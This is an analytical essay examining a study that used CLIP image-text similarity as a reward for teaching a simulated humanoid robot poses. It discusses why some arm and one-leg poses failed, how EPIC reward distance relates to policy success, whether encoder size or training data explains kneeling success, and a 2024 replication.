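The paper doesn't describe in words what the robots did in the failed episodes, but the rater's criteria suggest that they may have learned to stay on their feet while hardly moving their arms. The rater excluded hands on the chest for one pose and hands that touch without crossing for the other. Both positions are close to the robot's starting posture, with its arms curled towards its chest. This behaviour would fit the conjecture about CLIP, since a reward that barely responds to the arms gives the agent no reason to move them. It is only an inference, though, because the rater may have written the exclusions before watching any episodes.

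A success rate of 0% also doesn't rule out partial success. An episode in which the robot crosses its arms for 25 of the 100 steps counts as a failure, just like one in which it never crosses them.

The 64% for hands on hips is harder to interpret. All the episodes come from one policy and start from almost the same position, so a mixed result suggests that the policy was borderline on the criterion. It may have held the pose for about half of each episode, or kept its hands near the border between hips and chest. CLIP may therefore have partly distinguished this pose from plain standing, but the arms could also have settled near the hips by chance. An easy check would be to rate the "standing up" policy by the hands-on-hips criterion. If that policy also passed in many episodes, the 64% would be weak evidence about the reward. Another team later taught a different humanoid to put its hands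 on its hips with a reward from a diffusion model, which generates images.

### Are round feet to blame?

Other researchers also considered the robot's feet a problem. In *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) describe the original humanoid as having no feet. They wanted it to balance in many poses, so they added feet from another simulated humanoid and a motor at each ankle, which raised the number of torques from seventeen to nineteen. This supports the suspicion that the original body balances poorly, but it doesn't show how much the feet help it stand on one leg.

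The robot's round foot touches the floor at roughly a single point. A person on one leg balances partly by pressing down with the toes, the heel or one edge of the foot. The robot can't do this, so it has to swing its trunk, arms and free leg instead. That would make it very hard to stand on one leg for a minute, but the rater required only 50 steps, or about 0.75 seconds.

A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Treat the robot as a weight at height h above the foot, and let θ₀ be its initial tilt, measured from the foot to the centre of mass. If it makes no attempt to balance, the tilt after time t is approximately

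θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that grows almost exponentially. Suppose that h is one metre and that the robot lifts a foot while its centre of mass is ten centimetres to the side of the other one. The initial tilt is 5.7 degrees, and it reaches 20 degrees after about 0.62 seconds, or 41 steps. If the robot first shifts its weight to within five centimetres of the supporting foot, it takes about 0.84 seconds, or 56 steps. A strict rater might say that a robot tilted by 15 degrees is already losing its balance. Still, a modest shift of weight brings the robot close to the required time without any skill at balancing, so "impossible" seems too strong.

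Nor would the risk of falling necessarily have stopped the agent from trying. Let a frame on one leg earn d more than a frame on two legs, and let a frame on the floor earn f less. Compare a robot that stands on two legs throughout with one that lifts a foot at step 5 and is on the floor from step 46. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, the second robot gains

d (0.95⁵ + … + 0.95⁴⁵) ≈ 13.6 d

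and loses

f (0.95⁴⁶ + … + 0.95⁹⁹) ≈ 1.8 f

Lifting the foot increases the total reward if d is more than about an eighth of f. So if CLIP gave a clearly higher reward for standing on one leg than on two, the agent should have learned to lift a foot and fall over. The video on the project website is a rough check. A robot that lifts a foot and falls would suggest that the body was the problem, while one that stands steadily on both feet would suggest that CLIP hardly rewarded the pose or that the learning algorithm never found it.

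CLIP may also have misjudged this pose because it was given only one view. Cachet and colleagues found yoga poses that scored well from the front even though a side view showed a leg in the wrong place or a posture that could not stay upright. With one fixed camera, a leg raised backwards might look much like a leg on the floor.

### Are the arm poses too similar to standing?

The robot learned to stand with both arms raised, which also differs from plain standing only in the arms, so CLIP can distinguish at least some arm positions on this robot. Success may depend on how much a pose changes the body's outline. Raised arms change it a great deal (100% success). Hands on hips change it less, mainly by opening a gap between each arm and the trunk (64%). Crossed arms lie in front of the chest and barely change it (0%). The success rates would be expected to follow this order if CLIP relied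 heavily on outlines.

The robot's body, rather than CLIP, could also explain this order. Raising the arms is a simple movement, but crossing them may be difficult for this robot, whose shoulders turn about only two axes. A human shoulder can also rotate the upper arm around its own length, which brings a bent forearm across the chest. Rocamonde and colleagues mention the body as an obstacle only for standing on one leg.

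The learning algorithm could also have trouble with crossed arms. If both arms move inwards symmetrically, the hands collide in front of the chest, which is the near miss in the rater's criterion. For the arms to cross, one has to pass in front of the other. If the frames along the way score no higher than frames with the hands touching, the agent has no incentive to continue.

### Rewording, tuning and a second sentence

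Rocamonde and colleagues tried other wordings and training settings for these poses, but neither brought a major improvement. This is mild evidence that an unlucky choice of words didn't cause the failures. The paper doesn't list the alternative wordings, so it is unclear how much they differed. If they all described a standing robot with some further detail, they may all have had the same weakness.

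The team also tried goal-baseline regularization, which adjusts the reward using a second, neutral sentence, at strengths α of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The results were about the same at 0.2 as without it and got worse at higher values. They suggest that the technique may help small CLIP models more than large ones, or that it improved the reward too little to affect the trained robots. They could not investigate further because of the cost of having a person rate the episodes.

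Using "a humanoid robot" as the baseline for every pose may also have contributed to the failures. The goal sentence for kneeling adds only one word to the baseline, but the sentences for the failed poses add both "standing up" and a detail about the arms or the leg, so the line from baseline to goal represents two changes.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Take the baseline as the origin. Suppose that standing up moves an embedding three units in one direction, and that crossing the arms moves it one unit at right angles to that. The goal is then at (3, 1), and a robot that merely stands is at (3, 0). The squared distance between the two points is 1, of which 0.1 lies along the line from baseline to goal and 0.9 at right angles to it. Regularization shrinks only the second part, so a robot with crossed arms earns more than one that merely stands by

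½ [0.1 + 0.9 (1 − α)²]

This advantage is 0.50 without regularization, 0.34 at α = 0.2, 0.21 at α = 0.4 and 0.12 at α = 0.6. The strongest setting removes about three quarters of the incentive to cross the arms. It also reduces the noise from irrelevant parts of the picture, so it could help or hurt overall, but one would expect a loss at higher values of α if standing up dominates the line. With "a humanoid robot standing up" as the baseline, the line would represent only the arms, and the advantage would stay at 0.50 for every α while the noise shrank. Rocamonde and colleagues report no experiment with such a baseline.

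### Setting the joints by hand

Each pose may have failed because CLIP doesn't score it above plain standing, because the learning algorithm never found it, or because the body can't reach or hold it. The success rates don't show which, because they measure only the result of the whole process.

For kneeling, the team had a way to examine the reward on its own. They collected frames from many checkpoints, labelled each frame as kneeling or not, and compared the labels with the CLIP rewards. This doesn't work for a pose that no policy reaches, since there are few or no correct frames to label. But in a simulator a researcher can create the frames without any training:

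1. Set the joint angles directly, so that the robot stands with its arms crossed. Let the physics engine push apart any body parts that overlap, as Cachet and colleagues do with their poses. If no permitted angles produce the pose, the body is at fault.
2. Make a few hundred slightly different versions of the pose, and as many of plain standing. One frame of each is not enough, because Cachet and colleagues found that the scores fluctuate considerably between very similar poses.
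3. Render all the frames with the colours and camera used in training, and compute their CLIP rewards for the task sentence.
4. Pair every crossed-arms frame with every standing frame, and count how often the crossed-arms frame scores higher. A share near 50% means that CLIP can't tell the two poses apart, and a share near 100% means that it ranks them correctly.

Scoring near misses, such as hands that only touch, would also make the result easier to interpret, since they should score lower than the full pose. Raised arms can serve as a control, because the robot learned that pose and CLIP must have scored it above plain standing.

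These steps don't show whether the body can hold the pose, which matters most for standing on one leg. Training the same robot with a reward for bringing its joints closer to the chosen angles could test this. Cachet and colleagues train their controller this way. Their system first picks a pose by its CLIP-type score and then has the controller move the robot into it, so they can tell whether a failure comes from the choice of pose or from the control.

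| Can the trained robot hold the pose? | Does CLIP rank it above standing? | Most likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The CLIP reward |
| Yes | Yes | The learning algorithm |
| No | Yes | The body, or a pose too hard to learn even with an exact reward |
| No | No | More than one |

If CLIP ranks the finished pose correctly and the robot can hold it, scoring a series of poses between standing and the goal would still be worthwhile. The reward might fall halfway, when the arms are in front of the chest but not yet crossed. The agent would then have to pass through poses with lower rewards before reaching one with a higher reward, and the failure would be due partly to CLIP and partly to the algorithm.

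Rocamonde and colleagues report no test of this kind for the failed poses. Their explanation for the arm poses is plausible, but it is a conjecture about the reward, based on how the trained robots behaved.

### How well CLIP-type encoders recognise human poses

Tests on photographs of people give some evidence on whether the conjecture is right. In *Language as a Label*, Tang and Jacob (2025) used 285 photographs of people in three classes: sitting, standing, and walking or running. For each photograph, a model compared the image embedding with one sentence per class and chose the class with the highest cosine similarity. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The researchers tested three kinds of wording: the bare class name; a short phrase such as "a person standing still and upright"; and a description of the limbs such as "legs straight and torso vertical".

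| Wording | OpenCLIP | MetaCLIP 2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 71.2% | 68.8% | 36.5% |
| Short phrase | 52.6% | 55.1% | 31.6% |
| Position of the limbs | 62.8% | 56.5% | 31.2% |

The model called OpenCLIP here is one of OpenAI's smaller original CLIP models, and the other two are later models built on the same idea. SigLIP's accuracy is so close to chance that the setup may have been faulty, although Tang and Jacob attribute the result to its training method. The other two models do much better than chance but still misjudge about three in ten photographs, on a distinction people usually find easy. When they only had to tell sitting from walking or running, their accuracy rose above 90%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from adding standing, which can look much like walking in a still picture.

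More precise wording made both of the better models worse. Each class had only one sentence at each level of detail, so some of the loss may come from the particular sentences. Still, the result fits what happened with the humanoid, where rewording brought little improvement. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found a similar tendency in pictures of other subjects, where CLIP relied mainly on the overall label and made little use of details such as "fluffy tails". In "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed", the first part acts as the label, and a robot that is only standing already matches that part.

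Classification tests like this one are only indirect evidence about rewards. A classifier compares several sentences for one picture, whereas a reward compares many pictures for one sentence. Suppose the sentence for sitting scores 0.30 with a picture of someone sitting and 0.28 with a picture of someone standing, while the sentence for standing scores 0.25 and 0.27 with the same pictures. A classifier would label both pictures as sitting, which is wrong for the second. But each sentence scores higher with its own picture than with the other, so either would work as a reward. Classification accuracy can therefore understate how well an encoder would work for training a robot.

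This caution applies even more to a test on yoga poses. In *Exploring the Use of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training for Human Posture Classification*, Dobrzycki, Bernardos and colleagues (2023) selected clear photographs of six poses and gave CLIP sentences consisting of "Yoga pose" plus the pose's name. Without further training, the original CLIP encoders classified between 20.8% and 49.1% of the images correctly, compared with about 17% for guessing. Accuracy did not rise steadily with encoder size. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 53 images, where one image would change accuracy by almost two percentage points, so small differences between encoders mean little.

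The names were in Sanskrit, such as "Sarvangasana" for a shoulder stand, and Dobrzycki and colleagues suspect that CLIP had seen few such words in training. The test therefore measured vocabulary as much as posture recognition. After further training on 434 labelled photographs, one of the smaller encoders reached 99.1%, and it still reached 98.2% when numbers replaced the Sanskrit names. So a small encoder can learn from relatively few examples to tell six very different postures apart. But the extra training changed the encoder, so the result doesn't show that the original embeddings already contained the necessary detail.

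Even for everyday postures, the relevant part of the picture can be hard to isolate. *Leveraging Vision-Language Pre-training for Human Activity Recognition in Still Images* (2025) mapped which regions of a photograph influenced CLIP's output. The regions for standing, walking and sitting overlapped, and other objects in the scene added noise. The humanoid's bare surroundings should reduce the noise but not the overlap.

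*UniPose* (2024), which describes a system built specifically for human poses, attributes CLIP's weakness to its training on captions, which describe a picture as a whole and seldom say where each limb is. The system therefore adds a second image encoder, trained to locate the joints of the body. *Pose-RFT* (2025), on another such system, gives the same reason in much the same words and adopts the same remedy. Both papers use the weakness to justify their designs, so they are better evidence of what specialists believe than of how large the problem is. *MARVL* (2026) reports that rewards for robot arms also responded poorly to small physical changes, and that they shifted with the camera's viewpoint even when the robot had made no progress.

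Both failed arm poses also require one part of the body to touch another, which is difficult even for a model that works from exact joint angles. *PoseScript* (Delmas, Weinzaepfel and colleagues, 2022) trained such a model to match three-dimensional poses with written descriptions averaging about 50 words. Given a description and 1,234 poses to choose from, the best version ranked the right pose first 22% of the time and in the top ten 63% of the time. The paper reports that the model is particularly weak on poses with self-contact and attributes this to the small number of examples in its data. CLIP's training data should contain more examples, since photographs of people with crossed arms or hands on hips are common.

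## Four CLIP encoders compared on kneeling

Rocamonde and colleagues blamed the two failed arm poses on the current generation of CLIP models and expected better models to give better rewards. To see how much the model matters, they trained the humanoid to kneel using rewards from four CLIP models of different sizes. The success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest, ViT-bigG-14. Measured against human labels of individual frames, the rewards improved gradually with model size. Their forecast that VLMs will become more useful as rewards rests mainly on this experiment.

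### The four models

RN50 is one of OpenAI's original CLIP models. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture. The other three models come from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models on public data. Their image encoders are vision transformers (the "ViT" in their names), which cut a picture into square patches and relate the patches to one another. The 14 in their names is the width of a patch in pixels. All three take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so each divides a frame of the robot into the same 256 patches. The largest model therefore has more parameters for interpreting the robot's knees, but its picture of them has the same resolution as the other two models'.

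| Model | Parameters in the image encoder | Image-text pairs in the training data | ImageNet accuracy | Kneeling success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 38 million | 400 million | 59.6% | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 304 million | about 2 billion | 74.0% | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 632 million | about 2 billion | 78.0% | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 1.8 billion | about 2 billion | 80.1% | 100% |

*EVA-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) lists the sizes and accuracies of the three OpenCLIP models, and OpenCLIP's documentation page *pretrained models* lists those of RN50. ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs that a model sorts into the right category, out of 1,000, without having trained on labelled examples from ImageNet. The text encoders also grow, from 124 million parameters in ViT-L-14 to 695 million in ViT-bigG-14, bringing the largest model's total to 2.5 billion.

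Rocamonde and colleagues say, slightly inaccurately, that the OpenCLIP models were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images in many languages. According to the *Model Card for CLIP ViT-bigG/14*, that model was trained only on the English part, LAION-2B, and Beaumont (2022) reports the same for the other two in *Large Scale OpenCLIP*. Rocamonde and colleagues' 2023 paper doesn't identify the exact versions it used, and OpenCLIP also offers a ViT-L-14 trained on different data, with an ImageNet accuracy of 79.2%. The table assumes the LAION versions, which best fit the paper's description.

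ViT-bigG-14 is only 2.1 percentage points more accurate than ViT-H-14 on ImageNet. These accuracies alone gave no reason to expect one model to fail completely at kneeling and the other to succeed every time.

### Two training runs per model

The team trained the robot with two seeds for each model, half as many as in the main experiments. As far as the paper indicates, the reward was the plain cosine similarity, without a baseline sentence. A person then rated 100 episodes per model in the same way as before.

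Could the result be luck? Suppose that the size of the model made no difference, and that for any model there is a chance x that both runs fail. The chance that the three smaller models fail and the largest succeeds is then

x³ (1 − x)

This is at most about 0.11, at x = 0.75, so the result would be fairly unlikely without a real difference, though not extraordinary. The robot also knelt in 36% of episodes with the original textures and in 91% with the original camera, which is further evidence that ViT-bigG-14 wasn't just lucky. The 0% for ViT-H-14 is the weaker part of the comparison because it rests on two runs. If each run with that model had a 30% chance of success, both would still fail about half the time.

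The training settings may also have favoured the largest encoder. Rocamonde and colleagues tuned them on kneeling but don't say which encoder they used. If it was ViT-bigG-14, the runs with smaller encoders used settings chosen for a different reward.

The 50-step threshold for success probably explains little of the jump. A steady improvement in kneeling time would look sudden once it passed 50 steps, but the researchers also describe the raw labels for ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14 as starkly different.

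### Measuring a reward without training a policy

A success rate of 0% doesn't show whether a reward was nearly good enough or useless. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, a way to compare two rewards directly. Rocamonde and colleagues used it to compare each model's CLIP reward with human labels.

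Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because two rewards can have very different values and still lead to the same behaviour. Like adding a constant, multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The same is true of a less obvious change known as potential shaping. It assigns each state a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, Φ could be higher when the robot's torso is lower, so that the robot earns a bonus for going down and loses it again for getting up. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses cancel except at the two ends:

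γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer, and the second depends only on where the robot starts, so no policy can gain a lasting advantage from the bonus.

EPIC distance ignores all of these changes. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) puts it, the measure is "scale, shift and shaping invariant". The calculation has two steps. The first removes any shaping. Let m(x) = E[R(x, A, S′)] be the average reward for leaving state x, where E stands for an average over randomly drawn actions A and next states S′. Let M be the average of m over randomly drawn states. The adjusted reward is then

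C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γ m(s′) − γM

If somebody adds a potential Φ to the reward, the resulting changes in m and M cancel the change in R, so the result stays the same.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions. This correlation is 1 if one reward is an exact increasing linear function of the other, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. The distance is

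D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. A reward unrelated to the task has a correlation of 0 and so a distance of 0.71, which is the baseline for a bad encoder.

### The simple form for kneeling

For kneeling, the human labels act as the second reward. A frame gets 1 if the robot is kneeling and 0 if it isn't. Both this reward and the CLIP reward depend only on the state the robot has just reached, so m has the same value for every state. The two terms with γ are then equal and opposite, which leaves

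C(R)(s′) = R(s′) − E[R(S′)]

This is the original reward minus its average. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so ρ is simply the correlation between CLIP's scores and the labels. Let p be the share of kneeling frames, m₁ the average score of the kneeling frames, m₀ that of the others, and σ the standard deviation of all the scores together. Then

ρ = √( p(1 − p) ) · (m₁ − m₀) / σ

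Suppose half the frames show kneeling and score 0.04 higher on average than the rest, and σ is 0.025. The correlation is 0.5 · 0.04 / 0.025 = 0.8, and the distance is √(0.2 / 2) ≈ 0.32. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen kneeling frame outscores a randomly chosen other frame about 97% of the time. A reward with a distance of 0.32 can therefore rank most pairs of frames correctly.

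The formula divides the gap between the averages by the spread of the scores. Rocamonde and colleagues published histograms of each model's scores, with a caption that equates the gap itself with the correlation. But doubling all of a model's scores would double the gap without changing the correlation, so a wide gap is a good sign only if it is wide relative to the spread.

The distance also depends on the mix of frames. If the two groups of scores stay the same but only a tenth of the frames show kneeling, the overall standard deviation falls to about 0.019, the correlation falls to 0.62, and the distance rises to 0.43. A single EPIC distance therefore means little unless we know which frames it was computed on. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four encoders on the same frames, which is much safer.

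### A gradual improvement

To collect frames, the team took the training run with the highest CLIP reward from the largest model, ran each of its checkpoints for some episodes, and saved the images. One of the authors then labelled the images by the same criterion as for the trained robots. The early checkpoints presumably supplied many frames of a robot that had not yet learned to kneel.

The EPIC distance to these labels fell as the models got larger. The researchers describe the trend as close to log-linear, so each doubling in size reduces the distance by about the same amount. The image encoder grows by three doublings from RN50 to ViT-L-14, about one from there to ViT-H-14, and about one and a half from there to ViT-bigG-14. On this trend, the last step should reduce the distance only about half as much as the first. But the last step raised the success rate from 0% to 100%, while the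 first did not change it.

Rocamonde and colleagues call this a "sharp phase transition" and compare it to findings on large AI models, where overall performance improves predictably but particular abilities can appear suddenly. With only four models, it is hard to tell how sharp the transition was. ViT-bigG-14 has nearly three times as many parameters in its image encoder as ViT-H-14. OpenCLIP also offers ViT-g-14, whose image encoder falls between them with about one billion parameters. If that model had succeeded about 40% of the time, the change would have looked much more gradual.

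The team also calls EPIC distance a useful proxy that correlates well with the performance of trained policies. This experiment only weakly supports that claim. The three smaller models had three different distances but the same success rate, so the correlation depends on ViT-bigG-14 being best on both measures. Gleave and colleagues report that EPIC distance predicted how well training would go in their own tests on other tasks.

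Goal-baseline regularization, the adjustment with a second, neutral sentence, reduced the distance for all four models and helped the small ones most, perhaps because it removes noise that large encoders already handle better. But the team reports no policies trained on a small encoder with regularization. The three smaller models scored zero with the plain cosine, and they seem to have had the most to gain from the adjustment. Six more training runs with regularization, two for each small model, would have tested more fairly whether kneeling needs the largest encoder.

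### Why success can jump

The correlation covers all the labelled frames, but a trained agent spends most of its time in a few poses. A single wrong pose that scores higher than kneeling hardly affects the correlation, but it can determine what the agent learns.

Imagine 100 labelled states. CLIP gives 50 kneeling states a score of 0.28 and 49 others a score of 0.20. The last state is a wrong pose, perhaps a deep squat, and it scores 0.30. The kneeling states average 0.280 and the others 0.202, and the standard deviation of all 100 scores is about 0.040. The correlation is

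0.5 · (0.280 − 0.202) / 0.0402 ≈ 0.97

and the EPIC distance is 0.12. Both numbers look excellent. But if the robot can get into the squat and hold it, the policy with the highest return will squat and never kneel, because squatting earns 0.30 per step and kneeling earns 0.28.

Now let the encoder improve steadily. Keep all the other scores fixed and lower the score of the wrong pose by 0.02 at a time:

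| Score of the wrong pose | Correlation | EPIC distance | Pose with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.949 | 0.160 | Squatting |
| 0.31 | 0.963 | 0.136 | Squatting |
| 0.29 | 0.975 | 0.112 | Squatting |
| 0.27 | 0.985 | 0.087 | Kneeling |

The distance falls by about 0.024 at each step, but the best policy stays the same until the last step, when it switches from squatting to kneeling. The experiment had the same pattern, with a smooth trend in one measure and three failures followed by a success in the other. The numbers here are invented, so they aren't evidence that this happened to the humanoid, but they do show that the two results are compatible. The team did see behaviour that looked like reward hacking in preliminary runs with smaller models, which would fit this explanation.

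### Does the best policy depend only on the correlation?

In the squatting example, the best policy under the CLIP reward never kneels, even though the Pearson correlation is 0.97. This contradicts a claim Rocamonde and colleagues make in an appendix, that for yes-or-no goals the quality of the best policy "depends entirely on the Pearson correlation".

A reward with a much lower correlation can also produce a perfect policy. Suppose 25 of the kneeling states score 0.30, the other 25 score 0.21, and all 50 wrong states score 0.20. The correlation is only 0.65 and the distance is 0.42, because half of the kneeling states score almost the same as the wrong ones. But the highest-scoring states are all kneeling, so the best policy kneels, which is better behaviour than the reward with the higher correlation produces.

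The appendix also explains that if the correlation is positive, the sentence is more similar to goal states than to other states. This is true on average, but averages give little information about which states score highest or whether the robot can reach and hold them, and the best policy depends on both.

The original paper on EPIC makes a weaker claim. Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for one reward when another reward is the true one. They call this loss regret:

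regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the true reward, and K measures how well the collection of transitions covers what the best policies do. If a policy visits some transition ten times as often as it appears in the collection, K must be at least 10. As D approaches 0, so does the limit, so two rewards that agree perfectly on a collection with good coverage lead to equally good policies.

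For the squatting example, the limit is too loose to be informative. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, a robot that kneels forever earns 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 under the true reward, so no policy can lose more than 20. Take ‖R‖ as the root mean square of the labels, which is 0.71. Even if K were 1, its smallest possible value, the limit would be

16 · 1 · 0.71 · 0.12 · 20 ≈ 27

A policy that squats forever spends all its time in one of 100 equally common states, so K is at least 100 and the limit is above 2,700. The theorem is correct, but it holds even if the robot fails completely.

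A large distance does not guarantee failure either. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can guarantee failure in every environment. In their example, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies are equally good and a bad reward does no harm.

EPIC distance is still useful as the quick indication Rocamonde and colleagues wanted of how well CLIP separates kneeling frames from others, but it can't be used to predict whether a robot will learn to kneel. They come close to saying this in their main text, where they write that the exact point at which the agent succeeds is difficult to predict.

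### Frames from the largest model's own run

All the labelled frames came from a robot trained with ViT-bigG-14, which makes the comparison with the other models harder to interpret. An agent trained with ViT-H-14 would move towards whatever poses that encoder scores highly. If one of those poses is wrong and the robot trained with ViT-bigG-14 never adopted it, the labelled frames don't include it.

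This could completely hide a serious error. Removing the squat from the 100 states leaves 50 kneeling states that all score 0.28 and 49 others that all score 0.20, so the correlation is exactly 1 and the distance is 0. But the encoder still scores squatting above kneeling, and an agent trained with it would learn to squat. Gleave and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because no finite K can compensate for a transition that is missing from the collection.

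The measured distances may be too favourable for the smaller models. ViT-bigG-14 had a harder test, because any wrong pose it strongly favoured would probably have turned up during its own training. But the team chose that model's most highly rewarded run, and at least one of its runs ended in successful kneeling. Frames from a successful run tend to be labelled "kneeling" and to get high scores from ViT-bigG-14, which improves its correlation. These two biases work in opposite directions, and the published numbers don't show which is larger. Labelling some frames from a run with each of the four models and combining them would reduce both biases.

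The existing recordings would also allow a simple check on why ViT-H-14 failed:

1. Take the episodes in which the robot trained with ViT-bigG-14 kneels, and score every frame with ViT-H-14.
2. Score the episodes of the best policy trained with ViT-H-14 in the same way.
3. Compare the average discounted returns.

If ViT-H-14 gives the kneeling episodes a higher reward than those of its own robot, the learning algorithm failed to find the better policy. The reward may still have been partly responsible, for example if it was too noisy or changed too little between standing and kneeling. If the kneeling episodes get a lower reward, the encoder rewarded some other behaviour more, as in the squatting example, and more training would not have helped.

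The CLIP reward could be nearly flat, and EPIC distance would not show it. An encoder whose scores lie very close together has the same EPIC distance as one with the same pattern of scores spread ten times as wide. But very small differences in the reward could be too small to affect what SAC learns, depending on the size of its bonus for randomness.

### Size, data and compute

The paper attributes the improvement to "model scale", but RN50 differs from the other three models in image encoder design and training data as well as size. The trend the researchers describe as log-linear in model size also appears in a graph whose caption refers to training compute, which depends on the number of examples as well as the number of parameters.

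Training data can matter as much as encoder size. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), the study behind several of the OpenCLIP models, found that OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's models improve with scale in different ways despite identical architectures and similar training, and attributes the difference to the training data. A line through one OpenAI model and three OpenCLIP models therefore combines two scaling trends.

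Sun and colleagues' results include a test that is closer to recognising poses than ImageNet is. They gave each model a single frame from the middle of a short video and had it identify what was happening, mostly human actions. These are the average scores over four video collections:

| Model | Training data | Parameters in the image encoder | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | OpenCLIP | 304 million | 60.2 |
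| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 304 million | 65.7 |
| ViT-H-14 | OpenCLIP | 632 million | 65.3 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | OpenCLIP | 1.8 billion | 67.9 |

ViT-L-14 trained on OpenAI's data did slightly better than an OpenCLIP model twice its size. Changing the data raised ViT-L-14's score by 5.5 points, while going from ViT-H-14 to ViT-bigG-14 added 2.6. This makes it doubtful that the number of parameters alone decides how well a CLIP model recognises what a body is doing. The scores are for recognising actions in photographs, though, and someone would have to train the humanoid with OpenAI's ViT-L-14 to know whether its advantage carries over to rewarding a simulated robot for kneeling.

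ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14 are the most similar pair, since both are vision transformers trained on LAION-2B, but they differ in more than size. Wortsman (2023) describes training the larger one in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*. He doubled the batch size to about 160,000 pairs, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from more wrong ones. For most of the training, he also hid half of the patches in every image to save compute, then finished with complete images. The final model is an average of three versions, one of them trained further on images selected partly for their visual appeal. It was trained on about 39 billion examples, counting repeats, compared with 32 billion for ViT-H-14.

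These changes raised the large model's ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% after the main phase of training to 80.1% at the end. Still, if kneeling depended on one wrong pose scoring just below the right one, a small change in training could have mattered as much as the extra parameters. The experiment supports the claim that the best of these four models gave the best reward, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between the models.

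### "The largest publicly available CLIP model"

Rocamonde and colleagues write in their introduction that they could learn the four poses in their first figure (kneeling, the lotus position, the splits and standing with raised arms) only with the largest publicly available CLIP model. But they compared encoders only on kneeling. In an online summary, they explained that they didn't repeat the comparison for other poses because human evaluation was too expensive, and that they would expect similar results.

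That expectation about all four poses is a guess based on kneeling alone, and it may be right for some poses and wrong for others. A smaller encoder might be able to reward raised arms, because their outline is distinctive. The lotus position could be harder to recognise than kneeling, because an encoder has to distinguish folded legs from other ways of sitting.

The description of ViT-bigG-14 as the largest public model also appears to be wrong. In March 2023, seven months before the humanoid study, Sun and colleagues presented EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+, which has 5.0 billion parameters, 4.4 billion of them in the image encoder, and is twice as large as ViT-bigG-14 overall. They announced the release of their complete set of models and called OpenCLIP's model the previous largest one with open weights. Unless the release took more than half a year, a larger CLIP model was available when Rocamonde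 and colleagues published.

The mistake doesn't affect the success rates, since ViT-bigG-14 was still the largest of the four models tested. But it suggests that only the largest model in existence could teach a robot to kneel, which makes the method seem to have just become possible and to depend on even larger models. A larger model was already available to try, both on kneeling and on the poses that failed. It reached 82.0% on ImageNet, compared with 80.1% for ViT-bigG-14, after seeing 9 billion examples instead of 39 billion. It needed fewer examples partly because its training started with image encoders that had already learned from pictures in another way.

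A smaller model from the same release would be an even better test of whether size matters. EVA-02-CLIP-L/14 has the same total number of parameters (428 million) and the same input resolution as the ViT-L-14 that failed. Its ImageNet accuracy is 79.8%, almost equal to that of ViT-bigG-14, and its average on the single video frames is 66.5, between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14. If the humanoid learned to kneel with this model, a large encoder would not be necessary, and better training could replace most of the extra parameters. If it failed over several seeds, the case for size would be considerably stronger than it is with only the four models that Rocamonde and colleagues compared.

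## A repeat with a different humanoid and 25 outside raters

A year after the humanoid study, Luo, He and colleagues at Brown University repeated four of its poses with a different robot and had outside raters judge three of them (*Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, 2024). They are a different group from the one behind *MVR*. They used the CLIP reward with ViT-bigG-14 as a baseline for their own reward, TADPoLe, so if anything they stood to gain from CLIP's failure.

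### What changed

| | 2023 study | 2024 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Humanoid-v4 | Humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite |
| Learning algorithm | SAC | TD-MPC |
| Training steps per run | 10 million | 2 million |
| Steps per episode | 100 | 300 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Sentence for kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | "a person kneeling" |
| Policy judged | Highest CLIP reward among 312 checkpoints | Last checkpoint |
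| Judges | One of the authors, with a written criterion | 25 paid raters, with only the sentence |
| Material judged | 100 episodes | One video |

TD-MPC learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to plan. Before each action, it samples 512 candidate sequences of five actions, predicts the reward for each, keeps the best 64 and samples new candidates around them. It repeats this twelve times. This kind of planning usually needs less experience than SAC, so training for 2 million steps is a smaller disadvantage than it seems. Still, CLIP scored far fewer frames per run than in the original study.

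The higher discount factor should help the robot hold a pose. At 0.95, a hasty robot that falls at step 60 receives twice as much discounted reward as a careful one that stays in position until step 100. At 0.99, the careful robot receives more, 41 compared with 36.

Other changes could have helped or hurt. CLIP's training captions probably mention kneeling people far more often than kneeling robots, but the picture still shows a robot. Luo and colleagues made the ground look like green grass and the sky blue, but they describe no change to the robot's colours, which may have mattered a great deal in 2023.

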